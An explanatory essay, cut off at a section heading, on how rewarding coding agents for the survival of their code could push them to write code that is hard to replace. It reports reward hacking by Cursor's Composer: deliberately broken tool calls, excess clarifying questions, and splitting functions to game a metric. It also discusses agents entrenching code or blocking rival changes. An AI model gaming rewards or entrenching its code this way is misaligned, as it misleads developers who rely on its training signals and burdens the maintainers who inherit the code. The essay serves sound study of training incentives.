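# Entrenchment incentives when coding agents are rewarded for the survival of their own code

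## What it means to reward an agent for code that lasts

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code in a software project over many steps. Companies train these agents partly by scoring their work and adjusting the model to make behavior that scored well more likely. Most scores come within minutes, when automated tests pass or fail. Others can come days or weeks later, including one based on whether the agent's code is still in the project. A survival reward is a training or selection signal that rises the longer an agent's own code stays in place.

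Code can last because it is good or because it is hard to remove. Rewarding survival is appealing because maintainers tend to remove bad code, so the code that survives should be good. But a reward based only on survival also encourages code that is hard to remove. An agent entrenches its code when it makes that code harder to remove than its function requires.

### Repositories, merges and a module that reads dates

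A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. A commit is one recorded change to one or more files, stored with its author's name. A contributor who wants a change adopted opens a pull request. GitHub, a widely used repository host, defines this as a proposed set of changes that collaborators accept or reject. Accepting it merges the changes into the main version of the code. The maintainer is the person or agent who decides whether to keep, change or remove code.

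A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check its output. Many projects run theirs automatically on each new commit. Refactoring means reorganising the inside of a program to make it easier to understand and modify, without changing its visible behaviour (Fowler, 2004, *Definition Of Refactoring*).

Suppose a company that sends invoices asks a coding agent to write a module (a file of code that other files can use) for reading dates. Customers type them in different formats, such as 2026-03-04, 4 March 2026 and 3/4/26, and the module has to turn each into a proper date. It converts all thirty test strings correctly, and the maintainer merges the pull request. Within a few months forty other files use the module, including those for billing, payment reminders and tax reports. Then the company starts selling in Britain, where 3/4/26 means 3 April rather than 4 March,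 so someone has to change the module.

### How a score changes behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scores well. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process for a commercial coding agent. The training system samples a problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts, and updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) according to how good each solution was.

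Suppose the model writes the date module four times. Two attempts pass every test and score 1, and the other two fail at least one test and score 0. A common family of methods compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.5, so the passing attempts get +0.5 and the failing ones get −0.5. The update then makes the choices in the passing attempts slightly more probable and those in the failing attempts slightly less probable. Each update has very little effect, but training repeats this over a huge number of problems.

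Designers choose how to score the code, and they usually use tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers and concludes that running the code is the most faithful reward for fixing issues in a repository, with other signals in a supporting role. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to create such rewards. An agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the tests that covered the feature supply the score. The date module would suit this method well. The reward can also include more than tests, as when Cursor scores Composer 2's code for succinctness and good engineering practice.

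### What passing tests leave out

Of the two attempts that passed, one contains a single function that takes text and returns the programming language's standard date object. The other returns a custom structure holding the day, month, year, original text and a code for the format it guessed, so every other file has to extract what it needs from those fields. Both give thirty right answers, so both get +0.5, and training strengthens the two designs equally. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, that pass/fail rewards fail to separate attempts with good debugging from those with poor debugging.

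The difference shows up when the company expands to Britain, because replacing the plain function means rewriting one file, while replacing the bundle means opening forty, each with its own assumptions about what the pieces mean. Engineers at Google say that "software engineering is programming integrated over time", and a test suite that runs on merge day checks the code at only one point in that time.

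Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tested 23 combinations of model and setup on 21 small projects, with hidden tests of behaviour and hidden checks of structure. One task is similar to the date module example. The agent has to extend a small addition function, used throughout a codebase, to more types of number over three steps. Seventeen of the 23 combinations wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, where one general definition would have covered them all, and the copies passed every test. Across all the projects, 13.3% of outcomes passed the tests but failed the structural check. That figure depends on the benchmark's own definition of good structure, and nobody had to maintain the badly structured code afterwards.

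Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code. They removed the bodies of the relevant functions from existing coding problems, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the same tests as the human original. They then gave an agent a follow-on task that required building on the earlier code, once with the human version and once with the agent's. The agent did worse with agent code in 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, by 13.1 percentage points in the worst case. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to predict where this would happen, and small differences in how the code validated input and handled errors were better predictors. For example, a date module might return a blank for "31 February" or stop with an error, and if none of its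 thirty tests covers that date, nobody finds out which it does until another file depends on it.

Those experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models are much stronger, but they have improved less than one might expect on long sequences of changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then extend their own code through several rounds of new requirements. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already too complicated. The best model in that study, GPT-5.5, got 14.8% of the checkpoints right. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 13.3%. The scoring is harsh because an early mistake can spoil every later checkpoint.

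In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the same later tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. But when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was not already done by accident, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points for the agent's code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1). This suggests that agents' code is harder to build on mainly because some of it is broken, and that their working code is about as easy for the next agent to build on as the developers' code. Results from *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one feature over several stages, are consistent with this. After a failure, agents failed to notice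 the earlier error about 95% of the time.

This weakens the case for waiting. If the damage is mostly old tests that now fail, a developer can rerun the old tests on merge day instead of waiting six weeks. But there is probably still some reason to wait, because the agent code that Patel and colleagues compared had passed its tests and still caused problems later. The two studies may disagree because they looked at changes of different sizes. The typical developer patch in the benchmark by Pan and colleagues changes 17 lines in one file, whereas Patel and colleagues found their largest gap on a benchmark of long edits across many files. Bad structure may do little harm when changes are small.

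So developers have a reason, though a contested one, to want code scored after other people have worked with it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after merging, argues that getting code merged is not enough and urges toolmakers to build agents that "generate code that survives". In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they already track whether an agent's edits persist, among other outcomes. They also expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will be judging finished work.

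Cursor notes that a single score at the end of a very long run gives little information about which decision earned it. A survival score taken after six weeks also depends on what everyone else did to the repository in the meantime. The date module might be deleted because it was bad, or because the company dropped the product.

A reward can also come late without depending on whether the agent's own code survives. *SWE-CI* (2026) scores an agent on how well the whole codebase works over successive rounds of changes, with later rounds counting for more. An agent that removes its own date module in round three loses nothing if everything still runs, whereas under a survival reward it would lose any future reward for that module.

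### The code, the habit and the model

When people say an agent's work "persists", they may mean the code, the habit that produced it, or the model's own place in the project, and they can easily confuse the three.

The code is the text of the date module in the repository. The habit is the model's tendency to write modules like it, which is stored in the weights and so is present wherever the model is used. The model's place is the company's continued use of this model or its successor. One of these can easily last without another. The company could switch to a rival's agent tomorrow and keep the date module for ten years, or delete the module this afternoon and keep the agent.

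A survival reward gives an agent credit when its lines of code stay in a repository. Entrenchment is a property of the code, but the agent's habits matter too, because training strengthens whichever habits led to the reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes the general principle using "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected. If a model happened to return custom data structures from its date modules, and those modules happened to stay in place, a survival reward would produce a model that writes more of these structures.

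None of this requires the model to want its code to last. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about the kind of reinforcement learning described above, Turner points out that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but does not automatically become something the agent pursues. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success as such. An "incentive" to entrench may therefore just mean that the training process favours habits that entrench code.

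It can also be more deliberate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes, among the agents that training would favour, those that pursue reward and those that seek lasting influence as a means to some other goal. Either kind of agent, if it knew that surviving code was rewarded, could work out that a bundle is harder to remove than a plain date. Agents that never reason this way are also a concern for the code, so passing tests for scheming would not rule out the problem.

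A company can also reward survival without gradient updates. If it tries two versions of its agent and ships the one whose edits last longer, it has applied a survival reward by selection, whatever it trained them on.

### Entrenchment and its lookalikes

Replacement cost is the effort and risk of swapping a piece of code for an alternative, regardless of how good either one is. An agent entrenches its own code when it raises that code's replacement cost, or deters rival changes, beyond what the code's function requires.

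Forty files use the date module because forty files need dates, so replacing it will always involve the work of serving all forty. A sensible baseline for measuring entrenchment is the most easily replaced module that would have done the job equally well, which here is the plain function. If replacing the plain function takes an afternoon and replacing the bundle takes two weeks, the excess is two weeks less an afternoon. An agent can also entrench its code without a technical trick. If it reviews pull requests and keeps finding reasons to reject a rival date module, it deters the change even though the code itself is no harder to replace.

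Some code lasts because nobody needs to change it. The plain function may handle every format that customers type and stay unchanged for years. Its age alone doesn't distinguish it from entrenched code. The difference is replaceability, which is how easily someone other than the author could remove or rewrite the code while the system keeps working. Google describes sustainable code as code "able to react to necessary change", and the plain function does well by that standard even if it never needs to change.

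Other code lasts because its maintainers have good reason to guard it. If a module computes the legal deadlines for tax filings, a mistake could be expensive, and a maintainer may well make the module hard to change. On GitHub, a protected branch can block any merge that lacks the required checks or approvals, and code owners automatically receive a review request when someone proposes a change to their code. These measures make the code harder to replace, but the maintainer chose them for the sake of the system and can lift them. It would be different if an agent added the same rules around its own module without being asked.

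Careless code is much harder to tell apart from entrenched code, because line by line the two can be identical. The home-made bundle may be an ordinary blunder. The benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built did not reward agents for keeping their code in place, and most of them still wrote the version that is tedious to extend. Careless and entrenched code differ in why they are hard to change. If the same model were trained again without the survival reward, carelessness should turn up about as often as before, while entrenchment should become rarer. That comparison helps in evaluating a training method, but it is little help in judging whether a particular module is entrenched or just careless.

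Carelessness is also the most plausible origin of entrenchment, because training can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and models already write hard-to-replace code by accident. The bundle and the plain function receive the same reward for passing tests, but they may receive different rewards for survival. The question is whether rewarding survival moves agents away from date modules that nobody needs to change and towards ones that are too difficult to change.

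## Persistence signals already used with coding agents

No major developer appears to have published a training reward explicitly based on whether a coding agent's code survives. But some measure how much of an agent's code stays in place, use that measurement to help decide which version of the agent to ship, and train on user reactions that partly capture the same information.

Cursor has described the nearest case in the most detail. It makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its own models, called Composer, for the editor. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

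### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Coding agents mostly train in simulated projects. The person giving the instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, so Jackson and colleagues also train Composer on real users' sessions, a method they call "real-time RL".

Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, that Cursor has already released to users. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) from these sessions, turns the responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including an in-house benchmark called CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship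 several versions a day.

The speed matters because this kind of training works best when a model learns from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. This makes it hard to reward survival, because at one checkpoint every five hours, a reward that arrives after three weeks is for code the model wrote about a hundred checkpoints ago.

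In Cursor's A/B tests of the improved Composer 1.5, the measure of agent edits persisting in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no baselines, sample sizes, or minimum time an edit had to last to count.

Cursor's post reports persistence as an outcome of the test, but doesn't say that Composer is trained on it. The post says only that the reward comes from user responses and depends partly on the edits the model makes. Cursor has not published the reward formula, so persistence could be part of it. If it is, the window is probably short, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to catch code that a user immediately undoes, but far too short to expose the bundled date module.

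Cursor is more open about using persistence to improve its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and view of the project. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, defines "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor tries different harnesses on real users and compares their Keep Rates, along with speed, cost and a language model's judgment of whether users sound satisfied. To the extent that Keep Rate decides which harness ships, Cursor is rewarding code survival through selection. This doesn't change the model's weights, but a harness can still change what code an agent writes, for example through its instructions. Heule and Katz interpret a low Keep Rate as a sign that users had to fix the agent's work. That interpretation is reasonable over a few hours but less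 so over a year, and they don't say how long the intervals are.

### How models game these signals

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples. A survival reward would have the same flaw if it skipped code that was hard to trace, since an agent could then gain by making its failures untraceable.

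In the other, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of those questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many. Editing rates would have collapsed if Cursor had not changed the reward.

The arithmetic is easier to see in Tab, an older Cursor product that suggests a developer's next edit as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. Cursor wanted this from Tab because bad suggestions are distracting, but an agent that does nothing when asked to do a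 job is avoiding the job.

This also makes persistence figures harder to interpret, because a larger share of a model's edits will persist if it attempts only safe ones, even if it gets less done. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Composer's 2.28% could likewise reflect better edits, fewer risky ones, or both.

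Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric, though they don't say that Composer did this. This hack is the most like entrenchment of those they describe, because it changes the code itself. If a metric scores each function separately, cutting one long function into ten improves the score but leaves the next developer with ten pieces to follow. A survival reward could similarly lead to code that lasts longer but is no better.

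### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, but argue that it is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition a better model.

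This argument works well for hacks that annoy people immediately. Someone who asks for a feature and gets a fourth clarifying question will probably complain. Even in that case, Jackson and colleagues say they caught the problem through monitoring. Monitoring also matters where there are no users to complain. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained a later model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and used monitoring tools to find the reward hacking that resulted.

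The argument is much weaker for entrenchment. A maintainer who receives the bundled date module sees thirty correct dates and has nothing to complain about. Six months later the module is hard to change, but the person changing it may be someone else, who may well assume that dates are just fiddly. Even if they do complain, Cursor could have shipped more than 800 checkpoints in the meantime, and it would have to trace the complaint back to a habit of one of them. Monitoring would also be misleading. Cursor noticed the problem with clarifying questions because edit rates fell, but entrenched code would raise the persistence figure, which looks like progress.

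But Cursor's current loop probably gives Composer little reason to entrench its code. Within an hour, users mostly keep or reject code based on whether it works and whether they like it. Few other files depend on it by then, so it is easy to replace however it is written. The incentive would grow with a longer window, but even the few hours Cursor expects between user responses on longer jobs are much shorter than six months.

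### Retained code as a product metric

Code-completion tools had persistence metrics well before agents became common. Toolmakers usually counted how many suggestions users accepted, but a user can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou et al., 2022) therefore measured whether GitHub Copilot's completions remained unchanged or nearly unchanged after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, and compared these measures with survey answers from more than 2,000 developers.

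The acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive developers felt, though the correlation was only 0.24. Persistence was a weaker predictor, and it generally got weaker over longer periods. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a completion eventually becomes just part of the code, so nobody attributes later changes to Copilot. Feeling productive is different from having good code, and ten minutes is a short time, so we can't conclude much from this about survival over weeks. It does show that waiting longer doesn't automatically give a better measure of what users think.

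Companies adopted retention metrics. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) defines a "Strong Acceptance rate", which counts a suggestion only if the user doesn't delete it and edits less than half of it. The rate was 49.1%.

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub began optimising for accepted and retained characters as well, among other metrics. Its new model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub says it ships a model only when improvements hold up in real use, so retention helps to select models at GitHub too.

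GitHub names quality, relevance and helpfulness as the criteria for the reinforcement learning itself. An early version began to write longer completions and too many comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. When Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions, the model also started to leave long chains of reasoning in comments. Neither company blames a retention metric for this, but adding comments would be an easy way to score well on one, because they don't affect how the program runs and nobody urgently needs to remove them.

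Git AI's *Measure the ROI of agentic coding* advertises a product with a longer window, which tracks how much AI-written code is still in place after 30 days. A company could use this figure to choose between agents.

### Training on what users do

Other developers train on user behaviour without rewarding persistence directly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes the simplest signal, used in an open-source system that rewards a completion if the user presses Tab within ten seconds. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes using records of how developers edit to train a reward model, a separate model that scores completions. The company says this improved its completions as much as doubling the size of the completion model would have, but gives no formula.

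*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal closer to persistence. When a completion model makes a suggestion, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. It waits until the user moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, then takes the code that now sits between the two sides. A second model trims this code to a sensible length, and the system treats the result as the correct completion. Training on these completions raised the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud from 25.7% to 35.7%.

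Unlike a survival reward, this method doesn't reward the model for keeping its own text in place. If the user replaces a suggestion with something better, the model learns to write the better version. But the method also treats a mediocre suggestion as a correct answer if the user doesn't bother to fix it.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used what the company's senior engineers said to a coding assistant as a training signal. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of these conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team then trained a model to favour responses like the approved ones and avoid responses like the rejected ones. It solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, compared with 54.2% for a model that only imitated the same conversations.

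The team decided against training a reward model on this feedback, because a stronger agent tends to exploit the gap between such a model and what users want. The labelling model had to mark unclear reactions as neutral, and the team did not use neutral rounds to teach the agent which responses to prefer. A survival reward, by contrast, would keep rewarding code that nobody reacts to, because that code stays in place.

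### A proposal to reward survival directly

At least one public proposal does write survival into the reward. Integrity Studio's *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems* (2026) is a white paper from a small firm, prompted by a study that found agents' code lasting less well than human code. It proposes to score each merged change after 21 days:

R = 100S − 50C + 30M − 20L + 50T

S is the share of the agent's lines that are still unmodified, and C is the share that someone has modified, not counting deletions. M is higher for faster merges, L is higher for larger changes, and T is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't.

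Suppose the date module has 100 lines, solves the task and takes a day to merge. Under the paper's definitions, M is 0.5 and L is 0.1, so those terms and the task bonus add up to 63 points. In the second week, the company expands to Britain. If the agent wrote the plain function, a colleague replaces half its lines, and the agent gets 50 points for survival, or 113 in total. If it wrote the bundle, the colleague finds it too risky to change and works around it in other files. All 100 lines survive, and the agent gets 163 points in total, which is 50 more than for the plain function and equal to adding a second task bonus.

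Integrity Studio has not tested any of this and rates the evidence that agents can learn better coding from such a reward as "None". To deal with the three-week wait, it adds faster rewards, such as one for getting code merged quickly, and adjusts late rewards for how much the model has changed since it wrote the code.

The paper rates reward hacking as a high-probability risk, but its example is an agent that writes huge pull requests full of comments, and it doesn't discuss code that survives because it is hard to remove. Its main safeguard automatically withdraws a new model if 21-day survival falls more than 2% below the baseline, so a model that entrenched its code would pass easily.

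## What code survival measures and what it misses

Integrity Studio's formula depends heavily on the share of an agent's lines that nobody has changed after 21 days. Several research groups have measured how long agent code lasts in public repositories, and they disagree about whether it outlasts human code, in large part because they measured it differently. Their data also show that how long code lasts depends on many things besides its quality, including which file it is in.

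### Measuring how long a line lasts

Code survival is how long a line of code lasts after a maintainer merges the pull request that adds it, until a later commit changes or deletes it. Researchers study it with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for analyzing the time until an event. Many lines are still untouched when the study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because researchers know only that they lasted at least that long.

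Suppose researchers want to estimate the share of lines that last beyond 30 days. They follow ten lines, counting days from each line's merge. On day 10, someone changes two of them. Three more drop out on day 20 because they were 20 days old when the study ended. On day 30, someone changes one of the remaining five.

Treating the three censored lines as survivors gives 7 out of 10, or 70%, which is probably too high because someone may have changed them between days 20 and 30. Leaving them out gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, which is probably too low because it ignores the 20 days that they did last. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each line for as long as the researchers could see it. Each time a modification happens, it multiplies the running total by the share of lines under observation that escaped:

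S(30) = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over all modification times up to t, where d is the number of lines modified at each time and n is the number still unmodified and under observation just before it. The curve of S(t) starts at 100% and steps down with each modification.

Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people modify the lines that have lasted so far. If one day they change 10 of every 1,000 surviving human-written lines and 8 of every 1,000 surviving agent-written lines, the hazard ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer. Cox regression, the standard way to estimate the ratio, averages it over the whole period. It can also limit the comparison to lines from the same repository, which matters because some projects rewrite their code far more often than others.

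### Does agent code last longer than human code?

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the concern that agent code is disposable, meaning that maintainers merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. The study followed each of 648,959 lines of agent code for at least five months. The lines came from 2,794 merged pull requests across 215 repositories in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five coding agents.

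By the end of 2025, people had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. Within repositories, the hazard ratio for agent code relative to human code was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). These figures give every pull request equal weight, however many lines it adds. When Rahman and colleagues gave every line equal weight, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so the data were consistent with no difference. Both weightings are reasonable, but the first describes a typical pull request, while a few enormous pull requests dominate the second. The largest human pull request added more than 34,000 lines.

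The result also depended on the agent. Devin, which is sold as an autonomous engineer, had a ratio of 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11), so its code lasted about as long as human code. The other four agents, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, had a combined ratio of 0.76. But among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's ratio was 0.61, so the gap between the agents may partly reflect when their code was merged.

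A reward given after 21 days would miss most of the difference that Rahman and colleagues found between agent and human code. The ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first two weeks and fell to 0.65 only after 90 days. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed unmodified on average only 0.8 days longer than human lines.

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reports different results, based on checking the first commit of each pull request after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits from any agent studied, though the differences were small.

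In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller followed lines of code in 182 repositories for about a year and found no clear difference in survival between agent and human lines. The hazard ratio for agent lines relative to human lines was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. In the raw figures, agent lines survived more often, at 75.8% compared with 65.6% for human lines. But agent lines tended to be younger, so people had had less time to change them, and the raw figures also mix busy projects with quiet ones. Either problem could easily mislead a company that compared its agents by raw survival.

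*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted how many later commits touched each pull request's most-changed file within 90 days and divided by the number of lines the pull request had changed. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, and Codex and Devin were close to it. However, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so most of Claude Code's advantage probably comes from dividing by a larger line count. Its raw count of later commits differed negligibly from that of humans. An agent rewarded for this measure could improve its score by writing more lines.

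Kraishan also counted reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. Codex and Devin had similar rates of later changes, but Devin's pull requests were reverted more than twice as often. A survival reward that only checks whether a line is intact would treat a small improvement and a complete removal the same.

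### The same code can give different answers

In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab published *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which tests how much survival results depend on the method. They reanalyzed the code from their earlier study, varying choices such as how to follow a line through later commits and whether to compare code across repositories or only within them. This produced 88 versions of the analysis, half for Devin and half for the other four agents combined.

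| Agents | Agent code lasted longer | No clear difference | Agent code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

For the first group, the choice of method mostly affects how large the advantage looks. For Devin, a researcher could get any of the three answers, depending on which defensible method they chose.

One reason is that Devin's lines are very unevenly distributed. A single pull request added 36,537 of them, or 41.7% of the total, and people later modified only 4.8% of those. If every line counts equally, this pull request dominates the result and Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90. The ratio is 1.19 if every pull request counts equally, and 1.56 if every block of consecutive lines does.

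Lines in the same repository tend to change together. One commit can rewrite thousands of them, so those lines carry much less information than thousands of independent observations would. Rahman and colleagues found that ignoring this made the interval for Devin about 50 times too narrow. With that error, 15 of 22 cross-repository analyses appeared to show that people modify Devin's code sooner than human code. After they corrected it, only 3 did, about as many as when they randomly shuffled the labels.

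Lines of code are hard to track because they move. Inserting a line at the top of a file shifts every line below it down by one, and a program that looks for each line at its old position may report that they have all changed. When researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35.9% of the modifications reported by such a program were real. A method that recognises a line after it moves was right 98.7% of the time. A survival reward would need the second method, because the first could penalise an agent whenever a colleague added a line above its code.

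Repositories also contain automatically generated files and copies of other people's libraries, and projects often replace these all at once. Most of the lines in these files were in human pull requests. Including them in comparisons across repositories made human code look far less durable, with hazard ratios for agents of 0.38 to 0.39, compared with about 0.9 when they were excluded.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the other groups' methods to their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference when they pooled all the agents and compared code within repositories. Using Popescu and colleagues' method, they again found that code survival for Claude Code and Devin was below the human level after three weeks. Within repositories, though, only Copilot clearly differed from humans, and its code lasted longer.

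The best-supported conclusion is that Copilot's code lasted somewhat longer than human code in the same projects. The evidence on Devin is too weak to be reassuring, because only 31 repositories contained both its code and human code, and the comparison could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more. The agents studied were all in use before August 2025, so newer agents may well differ.

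### Why people change code

Code can be modified because it was broken or because someone wanted a new feature. Overall survival counts both the same way, which can hide a difference in how often code is corrected. Xia and Miller found that agent and human lines changed at similar overall rates, but bug fixes and other corrections changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

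That result depends on knowing why each commit happened. Researchers have usually relied on keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" in the commit message. Rahman and colleagues compared such rules with three language models on 618 commits that a person had labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38, while the models and combinations of them scored between 0.69 and 0.72. Two humans who labelled the same commits scored 0.68 with each other, so the models matched the human labels about as well as a second person did.

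The keyword rules overcount bug fixes. One commit restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass a project's automatic style check. The rules counted it as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:", but two of the three models classified it as an improvement. Across all 5,303 commits, the rules' labels indicated that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but none of the models' labels did.

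After correcting for the language models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about one in four modifying commits fixes a defect, for agent and human code alike. They also tried to reproduce the higher correction rate that Xia and Miller found for agent code. Their keyword rules gave a hazard ratio of 0.68 and the language models gave 1.37, but neither was statistically significant. These results don't refute the original finding, because Xia and Miller used a better classifier than the keyword rules. It matched human labels with a kappa of 0.94, though on only 100 commits. Whether agent code needs more bug fixes is still unclear.

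If the one-in-four estimate is roughly right, a simple survival reward has a problem, because about three quarters of the commits that would lower an agent's reward do not fix its mistakes.

### What a survival reward would pick up

Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict, at the time of merging, whether anyone would later modify a file that an agent had changed. One set of models used the words and symbols in the code. A simpler model used only the file's size and how often people had changed it in the previous three months. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen modified file above a randomly chosen unmodified one. Predictions from the code's text scored 0.70 and predictions from the file's size and change history scored 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

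So survival partly measures where code sits. If an agent writes two equally good functions and puts one in a file the team edits every day and the other in a file nobody has opened for months, the second will probably last longer. Quality may still matter, because the models' input was little more than a collection of words, which contains hardly any information about the code's design. The scores are also for whole files, and the models were barely better than chance at predicting which lines would change.

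An agent can easily raise its score by choosing where to put its code. In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues found that people were about 40% less likely at any moment to modify lines in test files, or in files created by the pull request. An agent rewarded for survival might therefore write more tests, which would often be useful. It might also put a second date function in a new file instead of improving the one everybody uses, leaving the company with two functions to maintain.

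Code survival also depends on the maintainers. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, people changed agent code faster relative to human code, by about 6% for every 10 percentage points. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the same agent could earn different survival rewards from a careful team and a careless one. Comparing the agent's code with other code in the same repository removes some of this noise, as long as there is enough other code.

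Some code lasts because nobody uses it. If a company stops sending paper invoices, the code that lays them out may remain for years with a perfect survival score. People also leave code alone because they are afraid to change it. Suppose the date module feeds the tax reports, and nobody remembers why it treats 29 February differently. An engineer who suspects a mistake may still decide that changing the module isn't worth the risk, especially if forty other files depend on it.

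Good code often changes because it is easy to build on. Colleagues may add features to a clear, well-tested function every month, but extend the tangled code next to it only when they have to. The survival reward would then be higher for the tangled code.

A more careful designer could fix some of this. The reward could ignore moved lines and formatting, compare agents only with other authors in the same repository, and subtract points only when a language model judges that a commit fixed a bug. Agents would then have an incentive to game commit messages, because they write many of them and the models in the follow-up labelled commits about as accurately from the message alone as when they also saw the code change. Even with perfect labels, the reward could penalize the wrong code. When engineers work around a bug in the date module by changing the billing code, the fix counts against the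 billing code and the date module loses no points.

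## Why a survival reward pays for raising the cost of replacement

When someone offers a better date module, the maintainer must decide whether the improvement justifies switching. A small model of that decision shows how a survival reward gives a coding agent an incentive to make its code hard to replace, and what the owner loses as a result.

### Value, replacement cost and a rival

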